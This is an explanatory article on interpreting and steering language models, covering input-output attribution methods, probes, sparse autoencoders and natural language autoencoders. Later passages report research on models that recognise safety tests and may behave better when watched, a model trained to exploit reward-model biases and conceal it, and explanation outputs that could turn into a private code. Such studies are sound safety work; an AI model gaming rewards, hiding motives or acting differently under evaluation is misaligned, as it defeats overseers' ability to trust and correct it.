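# Interpreting and controlling language models through intermediate grounded representations

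## What an intermediate grounded representation is

A language model predicts how a text continues by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which people cannot read directly. An intermediate grounded representation is a stage between the model's input and output that people can read, because something outside the model determines what its parts mean. It might be a layer of named concepts inside the network, or a set of reasoning steps or a short program that the model writes before it answers. Researchers who build such stages want to see why a model gave an answer and to change the answer by editing the stage.

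### From a sentence to a prediction

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued it with "Austin".

To get there, the model first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters. This sentence comes to about ten. For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and then passes all the lists through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as a pair of additions. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens and adds it to the list. A feedforward block then transforms the result at each token separately and adds its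 own output. The list of numbers at a given token after a given layer is a hidden state. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a running total:

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (aₙ + fₙ)

Here h₀ is the embedding, and aₖ and fₖ are what the attention and feedforward blocks of layer k added.

After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at "is" to score every token in its vocabulary. Each token has its own list of weights. The model multiplies the hidden state by those weights, number by number, and adds up the products to get the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total over the vocabulary. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. In this case, "Austin"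 was the most probable token.

Suppose someone stops the computation halfway up the stack and prints the hidden state at "is". In a typical large model, the printout is several thousand decimal numbers with no key. Most of these numbers have no meaning of their own, so a reader can't expect the 512th, say, to rise whenever the text has to do with Texas. A small example from *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why. It uses a hidden state of only three numbers, in which (1, 0, 0) stands for "noun", (0, 1, 0) for "singular" and (0, 0, 1) for "animal". The state for "dog" is then (1, 1, 1), which anyone with the key can read. If the first two axes are rotated by 45 degrees, "noun" becomes (0.71, 0.71, 0), "singular" becomes (−0.71, 0.71, 0) and "dog" becomes (0, 1.41, 1). The first number is now zero although the word is both a noun and singular,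 and the second number mixes the two. The rotation loses no information, and if the next step in the network includes the reverse rotation, the output is identical, as Ferrando and colleagues show for a simple linear network. Ordinary training rewards only the output, so it does not favour the readable version over any of the rotated ones.

Individual numbers are a little easier to interpret inside the feedforward blocks. The model applies a nonlinear function to each number separately there, which rules out free rotation and makes a single number, or neuron, more likely to mean something. But neurons are still typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several things that look unrelated to a person. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues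 call this a hypothesis, since neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

Hidden states still have meaning. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the model did represent it in between. To find it, Lindsey and colleagues had to train a second network, with 30 million features that stand in for the original model's neurons, and label the features by looking at the texts that activated them. They found a group of "Texas" features on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin", alongside a shortcut that bypassed the state. When they suppressed that group and switched on "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the Texas step was real. But explaining this one short sentence took a lot of machinery, and by their own estimate the method gave satisfying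 insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What grounding adds

An intermediate representation is anything a model computes or writes between its input and its output. Ferrando and colleagues use the phrase for hidden states alone, but a chain of reasoning that the model writes out before answering occupies the same place, and so does a database query or a program. A grounded representation is an intermediate representation whose parts answer to meanings or checks from outside the model. The thing that ties a part to its meaning is an anchor, and it can be a label, an example, a token or an external check. (Researchers also use the word for something else. In a 2018 method called Anchors, an anchor is an if-then rule that accounts for a single prediction. "Anchor rule" is a safer name for that.)

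The anchor is usually a human label. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a card for human readers. The card has a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. The label might be "Mediterranean cuisine", and a person who knows the subject can judge whether a passage contains that concept.

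An outside source or checker can also ground a representation. If a model links "Dallas" to an entry in a database, the entry specifies which Dallas is meant and which state it is in. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) calls this kind of link epistemic grounding. A model that has to add 36 and 59 could write a line of code and let a computer run it. The programming language then defines what the plus sign means, but running the code doesn't show whether addition was the right operation.

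The anchor may also be a thing in the world. In *A framework for auditing grounding claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2025) give the example of an artificial agent told to "Pick up the red mug". The words have to guide its action towards an actual mug, so success can be checked against the mug itself. One success is weak evidence of grounding, because the agent may have relied on an incidental cue or may fail when familiar words are combined in a new way. In their toy grid world, an agent interpreted each symbol accurately but failed on a held-out combination.

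Some of these anchors support stronger claims than others. Quigley and Maynard distinguish the meanings a system implements from an interpretation supplied by an outside auditor, which they count as part of the measuring instrument. A human label can easily be the second kind. Philosophers working on the symbol grounding problem, which asks how a symbol comes to be about anything, therefore want more than a label. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, lists perception and movement, reliable channels of information from the world, and taking part in a community that gives reasons, and argues that any grounding language models have comes from people. Someone who only wants to read a concept layer just needs the label to describe accurately what the variable carries, whether or not the model understands it.

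### Transparency and control

A model is transparent with respect to an output if a person can explain why the model produced it. A person has control if they can change the output predictably. The swap from Texas to California gave the researchers both transparency and control, but the two may not always occur together.

People can often interpret what a model represents without being able to fix its mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), probes (small classifiers that detect a property from hidden states) detected the model's knowledge almost perfectly, but interventions did not reliably correct its errors. Barez and colleagues report the same gap for mechanisms that researchers have confirmed by experiment, so the gap is not limited to probes, which detect that information is present but don't show whether the model used it. One reason for the gap is that when someone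 disables one part of a network, other parts can take over its function.

Control without transparency is easier to achieve. Researchers have found a direction in hidden states that makes a model refuse more requests when they add it and fewer when they subtract it. An operator can use this direction to control refusal without knowing why the model refused a particular request. Its effect also doesn't show how the model represents refusal, because the direction may be one of several structures that affect refusal. Madsen and colleagues argue more generally that a direction can be useful for steering a model (changing its output by altering its internal states) even if the model doesn't use that direction to make its predictions.

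Researchers differ on how much control should count. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want interpretability work to be judged by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field, though they do not want to discourage exploratory work. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, adds that explanations without control can frustrate users and that meaningful control may not be possible without explanations. The control people need also depends on their role. A developer can retrain a model, while a doctor or lawyer who uses it may want to enforce a rule but have no authority to change the weights. Grounded representations are appealing partly because such a person could read and edit the same named part.

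### Faithful explanations, and where they come from

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In an example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude adds 36 and 59 using one path through the network that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead describes the school method of carrying the 1, which is plausible but unfaithful. This does little harm in addition, but Jacovi and Goldberg ask the reader to imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may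 be the worst kind.

People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it makes sense to them, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users do better with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their results would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model produced its answer.

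Researchers therefore fall back on indirect tests. These rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats faithfulness as an open problem partly because the verdicts vary across tasks and models. The test that Madsen and colleagues propose suits grounded representations well. Suppose an explanation credits the concept "Texas" with 3 points of the logit for "Austin". Remove the concept, run the model again, and the logit should fall by about 3. In general they require that

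|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance chosen beforehand. They also require that training has prepared the model for the kind of change in question, because otherwise the new output may only show how the model behaves on input unlike anything it has met. A tolerance makes faithfulness a matter of degree, which is how Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should treat it. They doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation.

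Explanations also differ in when they are introduced. A post-hoc method explains a model after training, without changing how it was trained. Built-in interpretability makes a readable part belong to the model itself. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by requiring that the readable part lie on the path to the output, so that modifying it directly changes the output. A probe for "Texas" fails this test, because the model would still answer "Austin" if someone overwrote the probe's reading. A concept bottleneck, a layer that expresses the model's state as named concepts before the model computes its output, passes. The Dallas experiment is a less obvious case. Lindsey and colleagues did change the answer, but their method is still post-hoc because their features belong to a second network, and they had to carry each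 change back into the original model.

A model can pass the test even if its concepts contribute little to an answer or are inaccurately described. Gao and colleagues count hybrid designs as built-in even when some information bypasses the concepts through a side channel, and most of an answer could come through that channel. Madsen and colleagues therefore split each logit into the contributions of the concepts plus a remainder, and ask that the concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction. They also ask that each description be accurate. A variable labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender can lie on the path to the output and predict every effect of changing it, even though its label omits gender. Researchers regarded attention weights, the numbers that govern how much information a model takes from each earlier token, as inherently interpretable until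 later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same testing as any post-hoc method.

Researchers have taken five broad approaches to making language models readable. The first explains a model from outside by comparing its inputs with its outputs. The second looks for concepts in the hidden states the model already has. The third trains the model with a built-in layer of named concepts, and the fourth trains it with a lighter structure that doesn't require a full list of concepts. The fifth makes the model write its intermediate steps as sentences or code. The main disagreements are about whether predictions depend on the readable part, whether its labels are true, how much capability the model loses, and whether changing the readable part corrects what the model does.

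## Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs

The most general way to explain a language model is to alter its input slightly, record how the output changes, and work out which parts of the original input mattered. This requires no access to hidden states and no retraining, so it works on models available only through an API and can be used to compare models with quite different designs. It also doesn't reduce accuracy, because the model is unchanged.

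Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It labelled 94% of unseen posts correctly. But when they explained a single prediction, they found the classifier relying on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They could therefore tell, without looking inside the classifier, that its high score was partly an accident of the data.

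### A simple model fitted around one prediction

Their method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a local surrogate, a simple model that only has to imitate the original near one input. For a piece of text, LIME first describes the input as a list of words, each present or absent. It makes a few thousand variants by switching off random words, runs the original model on every variant and records the scores. Then it fits a weighted sum of a small number of words to those scores, giving more importance to variants that resemble the original text. In symbols, it looks for the sum g that minimises

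Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a variant, f(z) is the model's score for it, and π(z) is larger the closer z is to the original. The weights of the words in g are the explanation.

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the review "not bad" and gives a 0.9 probability of "positive" to the full phrase, 0.3 to "not" alone, 0.1 to "bad" alone and 0.5 when both words are missing. If all four inputs count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 0.25 and adds 0.3 for "not" and 0.1 for "bad". This gives the full phrase 0.65, well below the classifier's 0.9, because the sum cannot express that "bad" lowers the score by itself but raises it after "not".

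Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a model may be too nonlinear, even close to one input, for any weighted sum to be faithful. They suggest showing users how well the sum fits. The choice of parts also limits what the sum can explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent image patches will explain why. Gao and colleagues call the general problem a fidelity gap, since the explanation describes the surrogate, which only approximates the model.

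### Dividing a prediction among words

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, makes the sum come out right. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players who cooperated to earn it. Here the words are the players and the model's score is the payout. To find the credit for word i, one adds it to every possible subset S of the other words, notes how much the score changes each time, and takes a weighted average:

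φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S of the input words that leave out i, |S| is the number of words in S, n is the number of words in the input, and f(S) is the model's score when it is given only the words in S. The factorials give the probability that exactly the words in S come before i in a random ordering of the input words.

Two words have only two possible orders, which count equally. When "not" comes first, it moves the score from 0.5 to 0.3, a change of −0.2. When it comes second, it moves the score from 0.1 to 0.9, a change of +0.8. Its credit is the average, +0.3. For "bad", the changes are −0.4 and +0.6, for a credit of +0.1. Adding both credits to the starting score of 0.5 gives 0.9, exactly the model's score.

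Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of credits, the Shapley values, meets all three of these conditions. The credits must add up to the model's output, and a feature missing from the input must get no credit. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every context, its credit must not fall. LIME usually breaks one of these conditions because its weights π are chosen by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values. A twenty-word sentence has more than a million subsets of words, so exact calculation is rarely practical for text, and programs estimate the credits from a sample of subsets.

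*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the proof guarantees a unique answer only after someone has chosen how to compute f(S), the model's score when some words are missing. If a different way of removing "bad" gave "not" alone a score of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the credit for "not" would rise to 0.4 and the credit for "bad" would drop to zero. Both divisions are correct Shapley values, but "bad" gets credit in only one of them.

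### Rules that hold a prediction in place

A positive credit for "not" is also easy to misread. It describes the phrase "not bad", but a reader could expect "not" to push the prediction toward "positive" in "not good" as well. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addresses this problem with if-then rules. An anchor rule for the review might be that if the text contains "not" and "bad", the classifier will almost always predict "positive". The rule makes no prediction when either word is absent.

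A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same prediction as the original input. Its coverage is the share of all sampled inputs that satisfy it. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the method makes variants by swapping words for similar ones of the same part of speech. If 250 of 1,000 variants keep both "not" and "bad", and the classifier labels 245 of those 250 positive, the rule requiring both words has a precision of 98% and a coverage of 25%. A rule requiring only "not" might apply to 500 variants, of which the classifier labels 300 positive. That rule has twice the coverage, but its precision of 60% is far below the 95% threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues use.

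The search begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It then returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet the precision threshold with high confidence. Without the preference for coverage, the search could return a rule that repeats the whole input, which would be perfectly precise but apply to no other input. More recent work, such as *MAnchors* (2025), speeds up the search by reusing rules found earlier.

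Short rules can reveal how little of a question a model uses. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested an early version of the method on a model that answers questions about pictures. For one picture, the word "What" in the question was enough for the model to answer "banana" about 95% of the time, whether the question was about a mustache, a bed or the ground.

The 2018 paper also tested whether rules help people predict a model's output. Twenty-six students with some training in machine learning saw explanations and then predicted the output on new inputs or answered "I don't know". On one picture-question task, 93% of their predictions were right after they saw one anchor rule, compared with 57.5% after one LIME explanation and 61.5% with no explanation. However, students made predictions for only 32% of the questions after seeing the rule, compared with 71.5%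 after LIME, so much of the benefit came from knowing when not to guess. On data about released prisoners, one LIME explanation did as well as one rule. Rules also grow long when a prediction is a close call, and one salary prediction needed a rule with nine conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues think LIME may be the better choice in such cases.

### Editing the prompt or asking the model

These methods were built for classifiers that output a label. For a chat model that writes pages of text, listing the important words may not help much in explaining why it made a particular mistake. A counterfactual explanation instead identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output.

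*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an error made by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. In 26 of 30 attempts to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of tracing the calculation.

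Their system, CHIVE, finds cases like this automatically. An AI investigator looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and runs 5 to 15 prompt edits on each case, at a cost of about one or two dollars. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so repeated sampling matters, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive evidence about an explanation. An edit can still mislead if it changes several things at once, and some changes in the response seem to have no describable cause, as when a small rewording turns a story's heroine from Sarah into Anna. Karvonen and colleagues filter out both kinds of case.

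They also provide some unexpected support for explaining a model from its inputs and outputs alone. They gave another AI system a transcript and a proposed edit, and had it predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Three tools that describe a model's hidden states did not improve these predictions over the transcript alone. However, the test covered only tools that read hidden states, not methods that alter them.

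The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model why it gave its answer. As Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 showed, these self-explanations can be plausible but wrong. Researchers therefore test whether the explanations help someone predict the model's answers to related inputs, a property called simulatability. In an example from *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model's explanation is that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". This would be a bad policy, but if the explanation were accurate, an auditor could use it to predict the model's refusals.

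Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differ in one or two details. Five other models predicted the second answer, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

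Going from 80% to 85%, for instance, closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. Every model's explanations closed some of the gap, between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about the model itself. But between about 6% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men despite that principle.

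### Comparing the explanations on one test

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the same test on word credits, sentence credits and self-explanations. Three small open models answered both questions in each of 1,204 pairs from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which can't be answered from the passage. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted a model's second answer after seeing its first, with or without an explanation of the first. The credits came from MExGen, a method related to SHAP that alters parts of the input and measures the change in the generated text. The table gives the change in the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

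| Explanation given to the judge | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential word or short span | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Credits rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single words, the usual unit for LIME and SHAP, were almost useless here, while whole sentences helped a good deal. Fluent wording added little. The largest gains came from reasoning that the models wrote before answering, but Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average. So about three quarters of its benefit seems to come from information about the passage and the question, which any model could use, and the rest from information about Llama. This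 supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that an explanation can help people without being faithful.

The ranking may not hold for other tasks either. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, an earlier experiment with yes-or-no questions, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations written after the answer helped AI judges slightly more than reasoning written before it. Self-explanations also improved human participants' predictions.

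### When a word is missing

LIME and SHAP compare an input with versions that lack some of its parts, and a program has to fill the gaps with something. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes a version of Anchors that replaces words with "UNK". A model might then receive "This UNK is UNK bad", which is unlike almost all of its training text. If the model's score changes, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may be handling strange input badly.

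Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that altering an input can distort a model's predictions. A classifier correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image and left the tumour visible. They measure the distortion by comparing how often the model predicts each class on altered and on normal inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies match. If a model normally splits its predictions evenly between two classes and splits them 80 to 20 on altered inputs, the value is about 0.19. Dishonest developers can also exploit this weakness by building a model that uses race or gender on real inputs but not on the unusual ones that explanation methods produce.

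Ordinary prompt edits mostly avoid this problem, because a script with parameters named a and b is still a normal script. Replacing words with similar ones, as in the 2018 Anchors paper, also helps, but it measures the effect of replacing a word rather than removing it.

Another option is to use gradients, which measure how fast a score changes as each input number changes. An outsider can't get these through an ordinary interface. A plain gradient covers only a tiny change, and a model that is already 99% sure may barely react to one, even if losing the word would reverse its answer. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

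creditᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

For text, the xᵢ are the numbers in the word embeddings, and the credits add up to f(x) − f(x′). But the missing-input problem remains in a different form, because someone still has to choose a baseline that stands for "no information", and the points along the path are blends of embeddings that don't correspond to any actual text.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and fit a linear correction to its output scores, so that its predictions on altered inputs better match those on the originals. This reduced the bias on images, text and tables, often by more than retraining did. The correction requires the model's scores, which some interfaces don't provide, and the resulting explanation describes the corrected model rather than the original.

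Madsen and colleagues instead replace a random share of the tokens with a special mask token during training, and the model learns to restore the originals. The model thus learns to treat the mask as missing information, and inputs with masked words resemble its training data. Their language model Steerling-8B is trained this way. To calculate an input token's credit for an output token, they mask the input token and subtract the output token's new logit from its original one. If the logit for "Austin" is 9 on the full prompt and 4 with "Dallas" masked, "Dallas" gets a credit of 5.

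Masking a word is a good answer to the objection that the input is unfamiliar, but it hides which word is there without removing its place in the sentence. With "not" masked in "This movie is not bad", the model can still detect that a word comes before "bad" and may predict which one. The credit given to "not" then measures how much the word adds to what can be inferred from the context.

Some training on inputs with missing parts may also not be enough. When Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned models on inputs with about half the parts removed, the remaining bias was below 0.03 on three sets of medical images, but 0.17 and 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of medical exam questions. Madsen and colleagues use masks from the start of training, which should give the model far more practice with them. But only someone who can train the model can do this, so it loses the main advantage of explaining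 a model from its inputs and outputs.

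## Reading concepts from a trained model's internal states

Anyone with a model's weights can study its hidden states directly. Researchers who do this usually assume that ordinary training has already produced structure a person can read, so they don't need to build it in. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this assumption the Explanatory View. It rests on an unproven conjecture, Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises.

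These methods leave the model unchanged, so developers can use them on their strongest models, and they can find concepts that nobody thought to list in advance. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or Korean. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the model's hidden states into text and found references to the user's supposed native language well before the reply began. In one case, "Russian" appeared before the prompt had mentioned vodka. A list of concepts written in advance would probably not have included a user's hidden native language. These references led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a response still in the original language.

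### Probes, and information a model doesn't use

The simplest way to read a hidden state is to train a probe on it. To build one for "this text is about Texas", a researcher collects hidden states from many passages, labels each passage yes or no, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

w · h + b

is positive for the hidden states h of passages about Texas and negative for the others. The researcher's labels are the anchor. A probe is cheap to run and, being a single weighted sum, has little capacity to invent things that aren't in the hidden state. But it can only answer the question it was built for.

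A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. In the earlier example, the state for "dog" is (1, 1, 1), where the numbers stand for "noun", "singular" and "animal". Suppose the next step in the network uses only the second number to choose between "runs" and "run". A probe for "animal" would still be right every time. We would have to change the third number from 1 to 0 to find that it has no effect on the verb.

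### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

A sparse autoencoder does without labelled examples. It is a second network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each hidden state x as a sum of a few of them:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j and zⱼ is its activity, which is zero for most features at any one time. (There is usually a constant term as well.) Training minimises the average of

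‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

over many hidden states. The first part is the squared error of the rewritten state, and the second is a charge for activity. If λ is 0.1, switching on a feature at strength 3 costs 0.3, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by more than that. Many newer versions replace the charge with a limit on how many features can be active. After training, a person or another language model labels each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly.

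Researchers hope that these features match the concepts the model computes with, but the training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover the true features, using artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each data point. When some directions were much more common than others, as some concepts are in real text, four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all from among the most common.

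TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, was the exception. It recovered 43% of the directions in that test and 99.9% in an easier one where all directions were equally common. BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch of inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions in the easier test. A small design difference can therefore determine whether the method works, even when the reconstruction scores look fairly good.

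Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with baselines whose learning they had restricted. Each autoencoder had 73,728 features. In one baseline, the features' directions were random and never changed. In another, the patterns that activate each feature were random. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline started with random directions and let them change, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or more.

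The soft-frozen autoencoder did nearly as well as the fully trained one on almost every test. In one test, a language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second model used the description to guess which passages would activate the feature. The guesses were right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen autoencoder and 90% for the fully trained one. Another test involved editing one fact without changing related ones, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while leaving the language spoken there the same. On this test, the soft-frozen autoencoder scored as well as the fully trained one or slightly better.

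However, this baseline can still learn a good deal, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular to any given concept, and a turn of that size can raise the similarity from about 0 to 0.6. The two stricter baselines were clearly worse than a trained autoencoder at reconstruction, accounting for 58% and 60% of the variation compared with 85%, and they were also worse at editing facts.

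Strictly random directions did tie with trained ones at detecting a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single feature. Both scored 0.70, where chance is 0.50. The test uses whichever feature best separates positive from negative examples, and with 73,728 features to choose from, some will separate them well by luck. A feature that detects a concept well is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder found something the model uses.

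Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders themselves, and say a design that clearly beat the baselines would have stronger evidence. Researchers still use the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 introduced a new variant, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder, but continued use doesn't answer the criticism. The best answer is probably the TopK result, which shows that the method can recover true features under favourable conditions.

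### Turning a hidden state into text

Sparse autoencoders leave researchers with tens of thousands of features to label. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method, the natural language autoencoder, that generates text descriptions of hidden states directly. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns a hidden state into a few short passages of text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone.

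The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the hidden state h inserted where a token's embedding would normally go. It writes up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads this text. It is cut off at the layer that h came from, and a learned linear map turns its last hidden state into the reconstruction ĥ. Both are trained to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from the text to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because its output is made of discrete words, and it gets a higher reward for a description that leads to a smaller error.

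Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean hidden state)

A score of 0.7 means that the error is 30% of what it would be from always guessing the mean. Before the main training, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and wrote guesses about what a language model might be representing internally at the end of each one. Training both halves on these guesses brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

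The text also became more informative during training. On five tasks with known answers, such as inferring traits of the user, scores rose for all three Claude models tested. Some gains were small, and one classification score rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers also checked whether the text had become a private code between the two halves. Paraphrasing it, shuffling its points or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

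The researchers also edited the text to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the text for the preceding line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice, ran the old and new text through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's hidden state. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". This is decent evidence that the text captured something the model was using, although replacing the hidden state with the reconstructed one had no effect on this model.

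Anthropic has used the method mainly to look for things a model represents but doesn't write. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such recognition in 16% of runs on a destructive coding test, though the model never mentioned it. The signs also appeared on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

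These percentages are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the text for any of those tokens mentioned an evaluation, so a different sample size would have given different rates. On a blackmail test, the method detected recognition of the test less often than the model openly expressed it. But the rates changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic, and when they strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being in a test.

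They also set up an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fictional research about the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It had then learned to exploit those biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor won if it found the common motive behind the odd behaviours. Auditors without access to the target's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

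That is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed in more than five out of six games. The autoencoder helped auditors find the motive connecting the individual behaviours, but not more of the behaviours themselves. The choice of layer also mattered, as an autoencoder trained on a later one produced text about specific biases but not about reward models.

### Good reconstruction from false text

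None of this training directly rewards true text. The reconstructor only needs descriptions that distinguish one hidden state from another, so a code in which "dog" meant a baking recipe would work if both halves had learned it. In early runs without the guesses from Claude, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes saw the text become gibberish while the reconstruction score rose.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* independently tests the problem by training two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's honest guesses, and the other from deliberately false guesses by Claude. After reinforcement learning, the first scored 0.70 and the second 0.68, but a judge model found that 99.3% of the claims in the second autoencoder's descriptions did not fit the original passages. Even the first autoencoder became less accurate during reinforcement learning,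 with the share of its claims that fit the passages falling from 21% to 7.6%.

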